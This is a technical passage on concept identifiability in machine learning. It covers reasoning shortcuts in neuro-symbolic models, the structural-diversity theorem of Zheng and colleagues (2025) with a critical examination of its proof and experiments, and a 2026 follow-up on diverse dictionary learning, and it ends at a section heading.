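To measure how ambiguous a task is, researchers count the ways of misreading the concepts that leave every label correct. Let $g$ be a true combination of concepts, $r$ the rule, and $\alpha$ a function that gives the combination the network reports. The labels remain correct if

$$r(\alpha(g)) = r(g) \quad \text{for every combination } g \text{ in the training data}.$$

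Every such $\alpha$ that differs from the correct reading is a shortcut. For XOR, a network that looks at both digits together can map each of the four combinations to either of the two combinations that share its label. That gives $2^4 = 16$ functions, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network must read each digit separately, only the correct reading and the one that flips both digits remain.

Some rules are far more ambiguous. Suppose the label is the parity of the sum of two digits from 0 to 9, and the network reads both digits with the same function. It still predicts every label correctly if it maps each digit to any of the five digits with the same parity, or maps each to any of the five with the opposite parity. There are $2 \times 5^{10}$ such functions, almost 20 million, and only one reads every digit correctly. If the label is the sum itself and every pair of digits occurs, there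 are no shortcuts, because the sum of two copies of a digit determines the digit. The number of shortcuts depends on the data as well as the rule. If the training data contained only $0 + 1 = 1$, the network could read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, but a single example of $0 + 0 = 0$ would rule that out.

When the model also has to learn the rule, more shortcuts are possible. For XOR, it could negate $a$ alone and learn the rule "$a$ equals $b$" instead. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) extends an existing counting program to these joint shortcuts, and uses approximate counting where exact enumeration is too hard. In its experiments on parity, trained models tended to merge several digits into one concept. This suggests that training favors simple solutions, since predicting parity doesn't require telling all ten digits apart. Unlike the double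 negation, merging loses information, so it doesn't achieve even element-wise recovery.

### What can rule them out

A model can rely on a shortcut and still be highly accurate on the training data and on test data of the same kind. The overview by Marconato and colleagues traces shortcuts to the rule, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn and the loss, and groups remedies by which of these causes they address.

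Requiring the network to read the digits separately restricts what it can learn. For XOR, this cuts the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, which is to negate both concepts. Adding a second task removes that shortcut too. If the network must also predict "$a$ and $b$", negating both concepts turns $(1,1)$ into $(0,0)$ and gives the wrong answer.

Other remedies change the loss, either by requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts or by rewarding it for using all of them about equally often. Both discourage merging, but neither rules out the double negation, because the negated concepts carry the same information and, if zeros and ones are equally common, occur equally often. Prototype models, which represent each concept by a typical point in feature space and assign an image to the nearest one, have a similar limit. In the shortcuts that *Right for the Right Reasons*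 (2025) counts for these models, the images of a concept all lie nearest to the same prototype, but that prototype may have the wrong name.

Labelling some concepts directly can correct the names. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes using one labelled image per digit as an anchor. This is enough only if the network classifies other images of the digit the same way as the anchor. A sufficiently flexible network could classify the anchors correctly but swap the labels on all the other images. Prototypes make this less likely because they encourage the network to classify similar images alike.

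A more modest aim is for the model's predictions to reflect uncertainty about the concepts. In the XOR experiment, the networks that had learned the shortcut were highly confident in their wrong concepts. Many neuro-symbolic models predict each concept independently given the image, so they cannot represent the right kind of uncertainty. When the label is 1, the model should give $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ a 50% chance each. If it instead gives each concept an independent 50% chance of being true, all four combinations get 25%, and the predicted chance of label 1 falls to one half. Training on labels therefore pushes the model towards one of the two readings. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* showed in experiments that a model that can represent dependence between the concepts can predict the labels correctly while remaining uncertain about which reading is right.

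## Classes with different concept sets: the 2025 structural theorem

Comparing the two XOR classes gave no information about the digits. Comparing sharks with turtles is more informative, because each class affects different concepts. Zheng and colleagues ask whether such a pattern of effects is enough to separate the concepts, whatever their distributions. The theorems on time segments usually require $2n+1$ sufficiently different classes, whereas the 2025 theorem depends on which concepts each class affects.

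### Classes as switches

The model splits the concepts into a class-dependent part $z_A$, with $n_A$ concepts, and a class-independent part $z_B$, such as lighting and temperature. The two parts are independent given the class:

$$p(z \mid c) = p(z_A \mid c)\, p(z_B).$$

Here $c$ is a vector with one entry per class, which we can picture as a row of switches. A photograph of a turtle has the turtle switch on. The class-concept matrix $M$ has one row per concept and one column per class, with $M_{ij} = 1$ if switch $j$ affects concept $i$. Each class-dependent concept responds only to its own switches:

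$$p(z_A \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n_A} p(z_i \mid M_{i} \odot c).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $M_i \odot c$ is the vector $c$ with the switches that don't matter for concept $i$ set to zero.

A concept that a class "lacks" still has a value in that class because all densities are positive. Sharks, for example, have some value for "shell". If each photograph has one label, the formula gives "shell" the same default distribution in every class that lacks it. A zero in the matrix therefore means that the concept has its default distribution in that class.

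For their proofs, Zheng and colleagues also write the concepts as a function of the switches and noise, $z_A = g(c, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for everything else that makes one turtle differ from another. The derivative $\partial g_i / \partial c_j$ measures how much concept $i$ of a particular animal would change if we turned switch $j$ slightly. The matrix $M$ has a 1 wherever this derivative is non-zero for some $c$ and $\theta$.

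### What a pair of classes reveals

Let $A_a$ be the set of concepts that class $a$ affects. The concepts in $A_a$ but not in $A_b$ are unique to $a$ when we compare it with class $b$. The pairwise theorem says that the recovered versions of these unique concepts don't change when any concept of the other class changes, and the same holds with the classes swapped:

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_{\pi(A_a \setminus A_b)}}{\partial z_{A_b}} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat z_{\pi(A_b \setminus A_a)}}{\partial z_{A_a}} = 0,$$

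where $\pi$ is the unknown order of the recovered concepts. The theorem does not separate the unique concepts of one class from each other.

The theorem applies to any fitted model that is observationally equivalent to the true one and whose matrix $\hat M$ has no more ones than $M$. The effect of a class must also vary from case to case. If switch $j$ affects three concepts, there must be three combinations of $c$ and $\theta$ at which its columns of derivatives are linearly independent. Zheng and colleagues give the columns $(0,1,2)$ and $(0,3,4)$ as an example for a class that affects two concepts.

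For example, suppose the turtle switch raised shell size and flipper length by the same amount in every animal. The difference between the two would then not respond to the switch. A model built from their sum and difference would need only one 1 in its matrix where the true model needs two, so a preference for fewer ones would select the wrong model.

A corollary extends the theorem to any set of classes. If a class affects some concepts that no other class in the set affects, the recovered versions of those concepts do not depend on any concept of the other classes. We can choose the set freely, so a concept that two similar species share may still be separated from other concepts when we compare one of the two with species that do not share it.

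### How the proof works

Suppose that a fitted model gives every class the right distribution. Both generators are invertible, so an invertible map $t = \hat f^{-1} \circ f$ turns the true concepts of each photograph into the recovered ones, $\hat z = t(z)$. Now turn a switch slightly. By the chain rule,

$$D_c\, \hat g = T\, D_c\, g,$$

where $D_c$ denotes the table of derivatives with respect to the switches and $T$ has the entries $\partial \hat z_k / \partial z_i$. In other words, a class can move a recovered concept only by moving true concepts on which it depends.

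From here on, the proof looks only at which entries are zero. If class $j$ affects concept $i$, and recovered concept $k$ depends on concept $i$, then class $j$ should affect recovered concept $k$ too:

$$M_{ij} = 1 \;\text{ and }\; T_{ki} \neq 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \hat M_{kj} = 1.$$

This could fail only through cancellation. The class might also move a second concept whose effect on $k$ always offsets the first, as with shell size and flipper length. The condition on varied effects is meant to prevent this. When the columns are linearly independent, some weighted sum of them moves concept $i$ alone, so no other concept can cancel its influence on $k$.

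Next, the proof pairs recovered concepts with true ones. Because $T$ is invertible, its determinant is nonzero. The determinant is a sum of products, each with exactly one entry from every row and every column, so at least one product contains no zero. The entries in that product give a pairing $\pi$ in which recovered concept $\pi(i)$ depends on true concept $i$ for every $i$. By the implication, row $\pi(i)$ of $\hat M$ has a 1 wherever row $i$ of $M$ does.

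So $\hat M$ contains a reordered copy of $M$. Since $\hat M$ has no more ones than $M$, it has no room for anything else:

$$\hat M_{\pi(i)\,j} = M_{ij}.$$

The proof ends with a contradiction. Suppose the recovered shell depended on sleekness. The shark class affects sleekness, so it would also affect the recovered shell. But the recovered shell has the same row as the true shell, with a 0 for sharks. So the recovered shell cannot depend on sleekness or on any other concept that the shark class affects.

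### Which concepts can still mix

The same contradiction gives a more general rule. The rule and the consequences drawn from it here are this reference's own, not statements from the paper. Write $C(i)$ for the set of classes that affect concept $i$. Then recovered concept $i$ can depend on concept $v$ only if every class that has $v$ also has $i$:

$$T_{\pi(i)\,v} \neq 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; C(v) \subseteq C(i).$$

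The pairwise theorem follows at once. A concept unique to class $a$ lacks class $b$, while every concept of class $b$ has it.

The rule also helps explain *structural diversity*, the condition for recovering every class-dependent concept separately. In the paper's formulation, for each concept $i$ there must be a set $J$ of at least two classes such that exactly one class in $J$ affects $i$, and every other concept is affected by at least one of the remaining classes in $J$.

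Adding classes that lack $i$ to $J$ can only help, so we can let the rest of $J$ be all such classes. Structural diversity then requires every other concept to appear in at least one class that lacks $i$. With two or more class-dependent concepts, this means no concept's set of classes lies inside another's. Each recovered concept can then depend on only one true concept, which is the element-wise half of the global theorem.

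Combinatorics gives an upper limit on how many concepts can meet this condition. Sperner's theorem states that among the subsets of $u$ objects, the largest family in which no set lies inside another has

$$\binom{u}{\lfloor u/2 \rfloor}$$

members. Two classes therefore allow at most 2 concepts, four allow 6, six allow 20 and nine allow 126. To reach the maximum with six classes, every concept must have exactly three classes and no two concepts may have the same three.

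These 6 classes for 20 concepts can't be compared directly with the 41 that the $2n+1$ condition requires, because the two numbers count different things. The $2n+1$ condition counts groups of data whose distributions differ enough, and it can hold even if every class affects every concept. The structural theorem counts classes as switches, and it requires particular classes to have no effect on particular concepts. Six switches have 64 on-off settings, and the proof also uses settings in between. Sperner's number is the most concepts that structural diversity can cover, so six arbitrary classes may reveal far fewer than 20.

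### Two matrices

The running example in the paper has three class-dependent concepts and four classes.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Concepts 1, 2 and 3 appear in the sets of classes $\{1,4\}$, $\{2,3,4\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, respectively. None of these sets contains another, so the matrix satisfies structural diversity even though seven of its twelve entries are ones. Class 3 is enough to distinguish concept 1 from the other two, because it has both of them but not concept 1. Class 1 does the same for concept 2, and class 4 for concept 3. Class 2 is unnecessary, because removing it leaves $\{1,4\}$, $\{3,4\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, which still satisfy the condition. By Sperner's theorem, three classes allow at most three concepts.

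The shark-and-turtle example that opens the paper does not pass.

| | Shark | Turtle |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | 1 | 0 |
| Sleek body | 1 | 0 |
| Ocean | 1 | 1 |
| Shell | 0 | 1 |

It could not have passed, since two classes allow at most two concepts and it has four. The theorem still recovers "shell" separately, because no other concept's set of classes lies inside the set for "shell". "Predator" and "sleek body" have the same set, so they are recovered as a block that doesn't depend on "ocean" or "shell", though the two may be mixed with each other. The set for "ocean" contains all the others, so the recovered ocean concept could depend on all four.

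The independence assumption removes this last mixture, although Zheng and colleagues do not use it in this way. By the rule, the other three recovered concepts depend only on the other three true ones, which we write as a vector $s$. For any fixed $s$, the recovered ocean concept is an increasing or decreasing function of the true one. Within a class, the true ocean concept has the same distribution for every $s$, and so does the recovered one, because the fitted concepts must also be independent. Only one increasing function, the one that matches percentiles, turns the true concept's distribution into the recovered concept's, and only one decreasing function does. Because the map is smooth, it cannot switch between these two functions as $s$ varies. The function is therefore the same for every $s$, and the recovered ocean concept depends only on the true one.

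If we accept the support rule, concepts need different sets of classes, but one set can lie inside another. Structural diversity is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Under the weaker requirement, $u$ classes allow up to $2^u - 1$ class-dependent concepts, one for each non-empty set of classes. Two classes allow three, and in the example only the pair "predator" and "sleek body" remains unresolved.

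### Background concepts and the matrix itself

The global theorem also covers the class-independent concepts $z_B$, which are recoverable as a block, meaning that $\hat z_B = h(z_B)$ with $h$ invertible. No class affects these concepts, so $M$ provides no information about them. The proof instead uses a result from domain adaptation, the problem of training a classifier on several data sources and applying it to another.

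Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, assume that only some latents change between domains. For example, photographs may show the same objects against sand, trees or sky. They recover the $n_s$ changing latents individually from $2n_s + 1$ sufficiently different domains. If 3 of 100 latents change, they need 7 domains instead of 201. They then recover the remaining latents as a block, and Zheng and colleagues reuse the first three steps of that proof.

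These steps rely on a *variability* condition. Take any set $S$ of concept values that has positive probability, unless membership in $S$ depends on the background concepts alone. Some two classes $k$ and $l$ must then differ in how often it occurs:

$$\int_S p(z \mid k)\, dz \;\neq\; \int_S p(z \mid l)\, dz.$$

Suppose the recovered background depended on the shell. The set of photographs whose recovered background falls in some region would then involve the shell, and by the condition the frequency of that set would differ between two classes. This contradicts the fitted model, which gives the recovered background the same distribution in every class. *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2023) outlines a proof with the same structure. Zheng and colleagues regard the condition as very likely to hold in practice and emphasise that two classes can be enough to satisfy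 it, whereas earlier proofs needed at least $n_A + 1$.

To separate the background concepts from each other, Zheng and colleagues add a condition on how concepts affect pixels, called *structural sparsity*, from *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022). For each background concept, there must be a set of pixels where it is the only background concept that affects all of them. The fitted generator must also have no more non-zero derivatives than the true one. All concepts, class-dependent or not, are then element-wise identifiable.

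One step in the proof of the pairwise theorem shows that $\hat M$ equals $M$ up to the order of its rows, and this step does not use structural diversity. In the shark-and-turtle example, we would therefore learn that two concepts belong to sharks alone, one to turtles alone and one to both, even though the two shark concepts may be mixed.

### Older conditions with the same pattern

In 2022, Lachapelle and others introduced the idea of recovering latents from sparse effects. The extended version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), covers actions, interventions and time. In its example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball while someone steers the robot by remote control. The remote directly affects only the robot's position, which helps to separate that position from those of the tree and the ball. As in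 the 2025 theorem, a fitted model must match the data and have no more connections than the true model, and the auxiliary variable must have sufficiently varied effects. The learned graph is then correct up to the order of the latents.

They also state a subset rule, so the rule derived from the 2025 proof has a precedent. But theirs runs in the other direction. They differentiate log densities instead of individual samples and obtain

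$$\frac{\partial^2 \log \hat p}{\partial \hat z\, \partial c} = V^\top\, \frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial z\, \partial c}, \qquad V_{ik} = \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_k}.$$

The matrix $V$ describes how true concepts depend on recovered ones, and it appears transposed. The same reasoning about zeros now shows that true concept $i$ can depend on recovered concept $k$ only if $C(i) \subseteq C(k)$. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that inverting such a map preserves this property, so recovered concept $i$ can depend on true concept $v$ only if $C(i) \subseteq C(v)$. By this rule, the recovered "predator" could contain some "ocean", but the recovered "ocean" could not contain any "predator". The 2025 proof gives the opposite result.

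The disagreement disappears under structural diversity, because the condition that no set lies inside another is the same in both directions. For nested sets, whichever rule is used, the percentile argument removes the mixtures that rule permits. Only concepts with identical sets of classes remain mixed.

Structural sparsity has the same pattern, with pixels in place of classes. Some set of pixels shares only concept $i$ exactly when no other concept affects every pixel that $i$ affects. Under this condition, latents can be recovered without classes. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the condition to data with more observed variables than latents, as in photographs. Zheng and colleagues expect it to hold when pixels greatly outnumber background concepts.

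But a single concept that affects the whole image violates it. Lighting changes almost every pixel, including those that any other background concept affects, so no set of pixels can isolate the other concept. Since lighting is the paper's example of a background concept, the result that separates all concepts probably applies to few collections of photographs. Structural diversity avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict how class-dependent concepts affect pixels, which is its main advantage over the older condition.

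### How far the assumptions hold

Independence within each class is the easiest assumption to doubt. Suppose that a bird's weight equals its wingspan plus an independent remainder, in suitable units, and that some classes affect only the wingspan and others only the remainder. A model with independent concepts can fit these data perfectly with wingspan and the remainder as its concepts, but it will never learn weight as a concept because weight is not independent of wingspan. The theorem does not apply if the true concepts are weight and wingspan, and a good fit does not reveal this.

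Lachapelle and colleagues point out that the limit on the number of ones can be met without knowing the true matrix, by choosing a model with the fewest connections among all those that fit the data exactly. The true model is one of these candidates, so the chosen model cannot have more connections than the true one. On a finite sample, however, no model fits exactly. A strong preference for zeros may then delete weak but real effects, and a weak preference may keep spurious effects.

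Where it works, sparsity solves a problem that the time-segment theorems could not. In the earlier example, three classes had Gaussian concepts with variance 1 and means $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and a rotation by 45 degrees fit equally well. If the first class has both switches off and each of the others has one switch on, the true matrix needs two ones. After the rotation, each switch affects both concepts, so the matrix needs four ones and the sparsity requirement excludes the rotated model.

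The following objection and the later ones in this section, up to the discussion of the paper's own limits, are this reference's inferences from the paper's definitions, not published criticism. Without the first class, the means are $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, or $(2.1, 2.1)$ and $(-2.1, 2.1)$ after rotation. The second rotated concept no longer changes between the classes, and one switch accounts for the change in the first. The rotated matrix therefore needs only a single 1, while the true matrix still has two and satisfies structural diversity. At other angles both rotated concepts change, but one switch each is enough, so the rotated matrix still has no more ones than the true matrix.

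The proof avoids this counterexample by taking derivatives with respect to the class labels, which means changing one label while holding the other fixed. In a dataset of shark and turtle photographs, each photograph has one label set to 1 and the other to 0, so no two photographs differ in only one label. The data also contain no label values between 0 and 1. Many smooth functions fit the observed labels but have different derivatives, so the data do not determine where the derivatives are zero.

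Recovering the matrix has the same weakness. In the four-class example, concept 2 has classes 2, 3 and 4, which makes class 1 its default. If every photograph has one label, we can describe the same distributions by giving concept 2 classes 1, 2 and 3 and making class 4 the default. Both rows have three ones, so we cannot use sparsity to choose between them. Photographs with several labels or none would help. A proof that uses differences between classes instead of derivatives might also help, and Lachapelle and colleagues prove a separate theorem for discrete auxiliary variables.

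A subtler gap lies in the identity $D_c\, \hat g = T\, D_c\, g$. Observational equivalence ensures that the two models have the same distributions. The identity requires more, namely that they respond to a switch in the same way for every individual value of the noise $\theta$. To see the difference, let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, and let a concept equal

$$\theta_1 \cos c + \theta_2 \sin c.$$

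Varying $c$ changes the concept in almost every photograph, but the concept's distribution is a standard Gaussian for every $c$. A second model could ignore $c$ and draw the concept from that same distribution. No amount of data could distinguish the two models, even though the derivative of the concept with respect to $c$ is zero only in the second.

This matters because the theorem is about zeros in the table of derivatives. The approach of Lachapelle and colleagues does not have this gap, since two equivalent models must agree on densities, whatever noise they use. A similar proof would probably establish the element-wise part of the 2025 theorem, under a suitable condition on how the classes affect the densities. It would have to use independence within classes, and Lachapelle and colleagues say that their own argument fails without it. The steps in the 2025 proof that separate the class-dependent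 concepts never use their independence from one another. This probably means that the proof relies on the shared noise in a way that the data cannot justify.

The 2025 theorem also has a technical condition that nearly assumes the key step. The matrix $T$ varies between photographs, so one cannot simply add up columns from different photographs. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that some fixed matrix with the same zeros as $T$ sends the columns for class $j$ to vectors that are zero wherever column $j$ of $\hat M$ is zero. When the columns are linearly independent, this assumption is equivalent to the implication the proof is supposed to establish. They consider the condition mild because $T$ itself has this property at each photograph.

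The variability condition for the background is a more serious problem, because it can never hold as written. Call a photograph bright if its lighting is above the median. Let $S$ contain the photographs that are bright and have a large shell, together with those that are dim and have a small one. Lighting is independent of the shell within each class and has the same distribution in all classes, so

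$$P(S \mid c) = \tfrac12 P(\text{large} \mid c) + \tfrac12 P(\text{small} \mid c) = \tfrac12$$

for every class. Membership in $S$ depends on the shell, yet no two classes differ in how often $S$ occurs. Such a set exists whenever there is at least one class-dependent concept and one background concept.

The twist that Lopez and colleagues used for control and treated cells shows that the background block is not always recoverable. Suppose lighting and temperature are independent standard Gaussians, and a model replaces the pair with a copy rotated through an angle equal to the size of the shell. This model fits the data perfectly and has the correct class-concept matrix, but its "lighting" depends on the shell. The class-dependent concepts are unaffected in this example. Excluding the twist would require a different kind of assumption, such as the piecewise affine generators of Lopez and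 colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing classes cannot separate all concepts. In their example, a set of dog breeds all share the features "barks" and "furry", so the two concepts have the same set of classes and no comparison between breeds can tell them apart. They write that such cases still require assumptions from earlier theories, such as that each concept affects its own part of the image, or that the generator is linear or additive. They present structural diversity as a supplement to those assumptions, useful when little is known in advance about the concepts.

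## How the structural theorem was tested and extended

A method can work even if the proof behind it has gaps. Zheng and colleagues tried their method on simulated concepts and on seven image datasets. They could compare the result with the truth only in the simulations.

### Simulated concepts

They fitted GIN, an existing normalizing flow, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat p(x \mid \hat M \odot c)\right] + \lambda\,\lVert \hat M\rVert_1 .$$

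The first term is maximum likelihood within each class. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the learned class-concept matrix. It replaces the theorem's limit on the number of ones, because a count has no useful gradient. The replacement is imperfect because training can lower the penalty by shrinking an entry without making it zero. Zheng and colleagues put the same penalty on the generator's Jacobian to recover background concepts as well.

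They tried weights $\lambda$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept 0.1, which gave the best average MCC on the simulated data. This way of choosing the weight would not work for real photographs, because their true concepts are unknown.

Each dataset had 10,000 examples, and each setting had ten runs. The class-dependent concepts came from two Gaussian distributions with mean zero and variances between 0.5 and 3, and the background concepts came from one. The theorem allows any smooth distribution, but the simulations tested only Gaussians. An example could belong to several classes, so the simulations avoided the problem of photographs that have only one label.

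Zheng and colleagues mainly compared data whose class-concept matrix satisfied structural diversity with data generated the same way but with no structural condition imposed, which the paper calls the base model. They varied the number of concepts from 3 to 6 when all of them depended on the class, and from 4 to 10 when some were background concepts. They report the scores only as charts. MCC was higher and varied less between runs when the data satisfied structural diversity, and in the base model the flow failed to recover most concepts. Before computing the correlations, they used regression to transform each recovered coordinate, so a model that returned the cube of a concept would not score lower for it.

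These results show that a flow can find the concepts when the matrix has the right pattern. Zheng and colleagues also take them to suggest that the conditions are necessary, but the evidence for this is weaker. A matrix drawn without the conditions may still satisfy structural diversity by chance, and a flow may fail on 10,000 examples even when the data determine the concepts.

### When older conditions fail

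A supplementary experiment shows how easily the two kinds of failure can be confused. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when data partly violate the conditions of earlier theorems. In one set of runs, a random number of concepts, up to half of the total, violated structural sparsity, the condition on which pixels each concept affects. In another set, they provided only $n+1$ of the required $2n+1$ classes, each a Gaussian with mean zero and randomly drawn variances. Recovery was unreliable in both cases and better on data with structural diversity.

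But the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues shows that $n+1$ suitable classes are enough for Gaussians whose variances change, and randomly drawn variances are almost certain to be suitable. So the second set of runs had the information needed to recover the concepts. The flow failed to extract it, perhaps because 10,000 examples were too few or because training stopped at a poor solution. Data with structural diversity may simply be easier to fit.

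A further experiment broke structural diversity for one randomly chosen concept and varied the total number of concepts. This is a good way to test the 2025 theorem's distinctive claim that when some concepts violate the condition, others remain recoverable. However, Zheng and colleagues used two standard disentanglement scores, each of which summarises all concepts in one number. A lower average doesn't show whether recovery failed only for the chosen concept or for others too. Separate scores for each concept would have answered this question.

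The comparisons vary the data and fit a flow by likelihood each time. None of the baselines is a contrastive encoder, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether contrastive training would find the same concepts.

### Sleeves, heels and faces

With real images, Zheng and colleagues mostly rely on pictures. They pick the recovered coordinates with the largest standard deviations, change the value of one coordinate, and show the images that the model produces. A heat map marks the pixels that change most. They then describe in words what seems to vary:

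| Dataset | Images shown | Concepts named |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | pullovers | sleeve length, torso length, shoulder width |
| Fashion-MNIST | ankle boots | heel height, ankle width, toe box width |
| EMNIST | handwritten digits | angle, height, thickness |
| AnimalFace | pandas | "ursid", "monochrome" |
| Flower102 | flowers of one class | "blooming" |
| CUB-200-2011 | birds | colour, orientation, size |
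| AWA2 | animals | number of animals, orientation, size |
| FFHQ | human faces | age, makeup and gender, each a mixture |

Zheng and colleagues based the names on their own reading of the pictures, and they describe no check by independent raters. The choice of coordinates is also somewhat arbitrary, because element-wise recovery leaves the scale of each concept unknown. A large standard deviation may therefore reflect the network's units more than the concept's importance.

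Two of the tests concern stability. The flower concept looked the same across different angles and surroundings, and the three pullover concepts appeared again after Zheng and colleagues corrupted the images with non-additive noise. These results are useful, but a coordinate that blends two concepts could be just as stable.

Structural diversity probably does not explain the pullover result either. Clothes with sleeves generally have a torso and shoulders too, so these three concepts probably have the same set of classes. If so, they are like "barks" and "furry" among dog breeds, and the theorem guarantees only that they can be recovered as a block. If the flow separated them, something else must have helped, such as the assumed shape of the latent distribution or the architecture. Similarly, if birds of every species face left and right equally often, orientation is a background concept,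 and comparing species gives no information about it.

The concepts did not separate on FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 photographs of faces. The coordinate for age changed the skin, eyes and face shape together. The makeup coordinate combined lipstick, eye shadow and powder, and the gender coordinate combined hairstyle, head shape and eyes. Zheng and colleagues see this as consistent with their theorem on pairs of classes, under which a comparison can isolate a group of concepts without separating its members. This reading is reasonable because skin and face shape both change with age, so comparing age groups cannot separate them.

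Separated sleeves count as support for the global theorem and mixed faces count as support for the pairwise one, so without a prediction made in advance, almost any set of pictures would fit the theory. The learned class-concept matrix could provide that prediction, since it implies which concepts should separate and which may stay mixed. Zheng and colleagues show the generated images but not the matrices.

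The simulations also cannot show whether real data on birds, clothes or faces satisfy structural diversity, because they compare matrices built to satisfy it with matrices built without it. Testing this would require data in which people had recorded both the concepts and how their distributions change from class to class.

### A disentanglement score of 16.5

For images, Zheng and colleagues report a mutual information gap (MIG) of 8.135 and a DCI score of 16.533, and conclude that these indicate "strong disentanglement". These scores are hard to interpret because neither metric can exceed 1. For each true factor, MIG takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about it and divides the difference in that information by the factor's entropy. The DCI disentanglement score measures how far each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor.

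The figures are presumably percentages, which would make them 0.081 and 0.165. A MIG of 0.081 means that, on average, the coordinate most informative about a factor exceeds the second most informative by only 8% of the information needed to determine that factor, which is weak disentanglement by ordinary standards. The paper also leaves unclear which data the two numbers describe. It says it uses MIG and DCI for the synthetic datasets, and charts them there, but it lists these single values alongside the results for CUB-200-2011 (11,788 images of 200 kinds of birds) and AWA2 (37,322 images of 50 kinds of animals), without separating the two.

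Two other scores concern image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (8.11) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and the Perceptual Path Length (30.938) measures how smoothly images change as the latents change. A model could do well on both even if its latents thoroughly mixed the concepts.

### Comparing pixels instead of classes

In the follow-up paper *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use no class labels. They compare groups of observed variables, such as different regions of an image, and ask which latents affect each group. The model is again $x = g(z)$ with a smooth, invertible generator, and the latents need not be independent.

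For a group $K$ of observed variables, let $I_K$ be the set of latents that affect at least one variable in the group. With two groups, $K$ and $V$, we can sort the latents into

- the intersection $I_K \cap I_V$, which affects both groups,
- the complements $I_K \setminus I_V$ and $I_V \setminus I_K$, which affect only one, and
- the symmetric difference $I_K \,\Delta\, I_V$, which is the two complements taken together.

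Suppose that a fitted model has the same data distribution as the true one and its Jacobian has no more non-zero entries. Under a condition on varied effects like the one in the 2025 theorem, the main result states that, after a suitable reordering, a true latent $z_i$ does not depend on a recovered latent $\hat z_j$ in any of these cases:

| Guarantee | True latent $i$ is in | Recovered latent $j$ is in |
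|---|---|---|
| Intersection | $I_K \cap I_V$ | $I_K \,\Delta\, I_V$ |
| Symmetric difference | $I_K \,\Delta\, I_V$ | $I_K \cap I_V$ |
| Complement | one of $I_K \setminus I_V$ and $I_V \setminus I_K$ | the other |

One can apply the result to many pairs of groups and combine the answers. Every region in a Venn diagram of the sets should then be recoverable as a block. If each latent is alone in its region, every latent should be recoverable separately.

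As an example, take a fixed underwater camera and divide its pictures into a top, a middle and a bottom strip. There are four latents:

| Latent | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shark size | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Surface waves | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turtle's shell | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Shark size is the only latent in the region "top and middle but not bottom", and two comparisons isolate it. The first compares the top strip with the middle one. Sunlight and shark size are in the intersection and the waves are in the symmetric difference, so this separates shark size from the waves. The second treats the top and middle strips as one group and compares it with the bottom strip. Shark size and the turtle's shell are in opposite complements, so this separates them. It also separates shark size from sunlight, because sunlight is in the intersection and shark size is in the symmetric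 difference.

### A counterexample with two latents

The last step does not work without a further assumption. Keep only shark size $z_1$ and sunlight $z_2$, and let the brightness of two pixels be

$$x_1 = z_1 + z_2^2, \qquad x_2 = z_2 .$$

Sunlight affects both pixels and the shark affects only the first. Now define new latents $\hat z_1 = z_1 - z_2$ and $\hat z_2 = z_2$. In terms of these,

$$x_1 = \hat z_1 + \hat z_2 + \hat z_2^2, \qquad x_2 = \hat z_2 .$$

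The second model produces the same pictures and has the same three connections between latents and pixels. But $z_1 = \hat z_1 + \hat z_2$, so the true shark size depends on the recovered sunlight, a dependence the symmetric-difference guarantee rules out. The example satisfies the theorem's other conditions. It satisfies the one on varied effects because the derivatives of $x_1$ are $(1, 0)$ when $z_2 = 0$ and $(1, 2)$ when $z_2 = 1$.

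This is the nested-set problem from the shark-and-turtle matrix, with pixels in place of classes. Sunlight affects every pixel the shark affects, so a model can move some sunlight into the shark coordinate without adding a connection. The intersection and complement guarantees still hold because, in those cases, the true latent affects some variable that the other latent does not.

If we require $z_1$ and $z_2$ to be independent, the counterexample disappears, because $z_1 - z_2$ is then correlated with $z_2$ and the second model no longer qualifies. The percentile argument that separated "ocean" from the other concepts would also rule out nonlinear mixtures of this kind. But the 2026 paper presents not assuming independence as one of its advantages over ICA.

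The same example meets the paper's condition for recovering every latent separately, called sufficient diversity, yet the model with $\hat z_1 = z_1 - z_2$ does not recover shark size. Sufficient diversity requires each latent to meet at least one of three conditions. Roughly, within some set of observed variables, it must be the only latent that affects one variable and none of the others, the only one shared by all variables but one, or the only one shared by all of them (structural sparsity). Shark size meets the first condition and sunlight meets the third. The example would not qualify if every latent had to meet the third.

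The theorem also has a simpler limitation with photographs, because a latent counts as affecting a pixel if it does so for at least one setting of the latents. The underwater camera example worked because the shark kept to the upper two strips. If the shark can swim anywhere, its size affects each pixel in at least one picture, so it affects the same set of pixels as sunlight. When all latents affect all pixels, both complements are empty and the theorem guarantees nothing. In the 2026 paper, Zheng and colleagues stress that diversity can hold in nearly fully connected structures, which is true, but ordinary photo collections may well be fully connected.

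### How much the penalty helps

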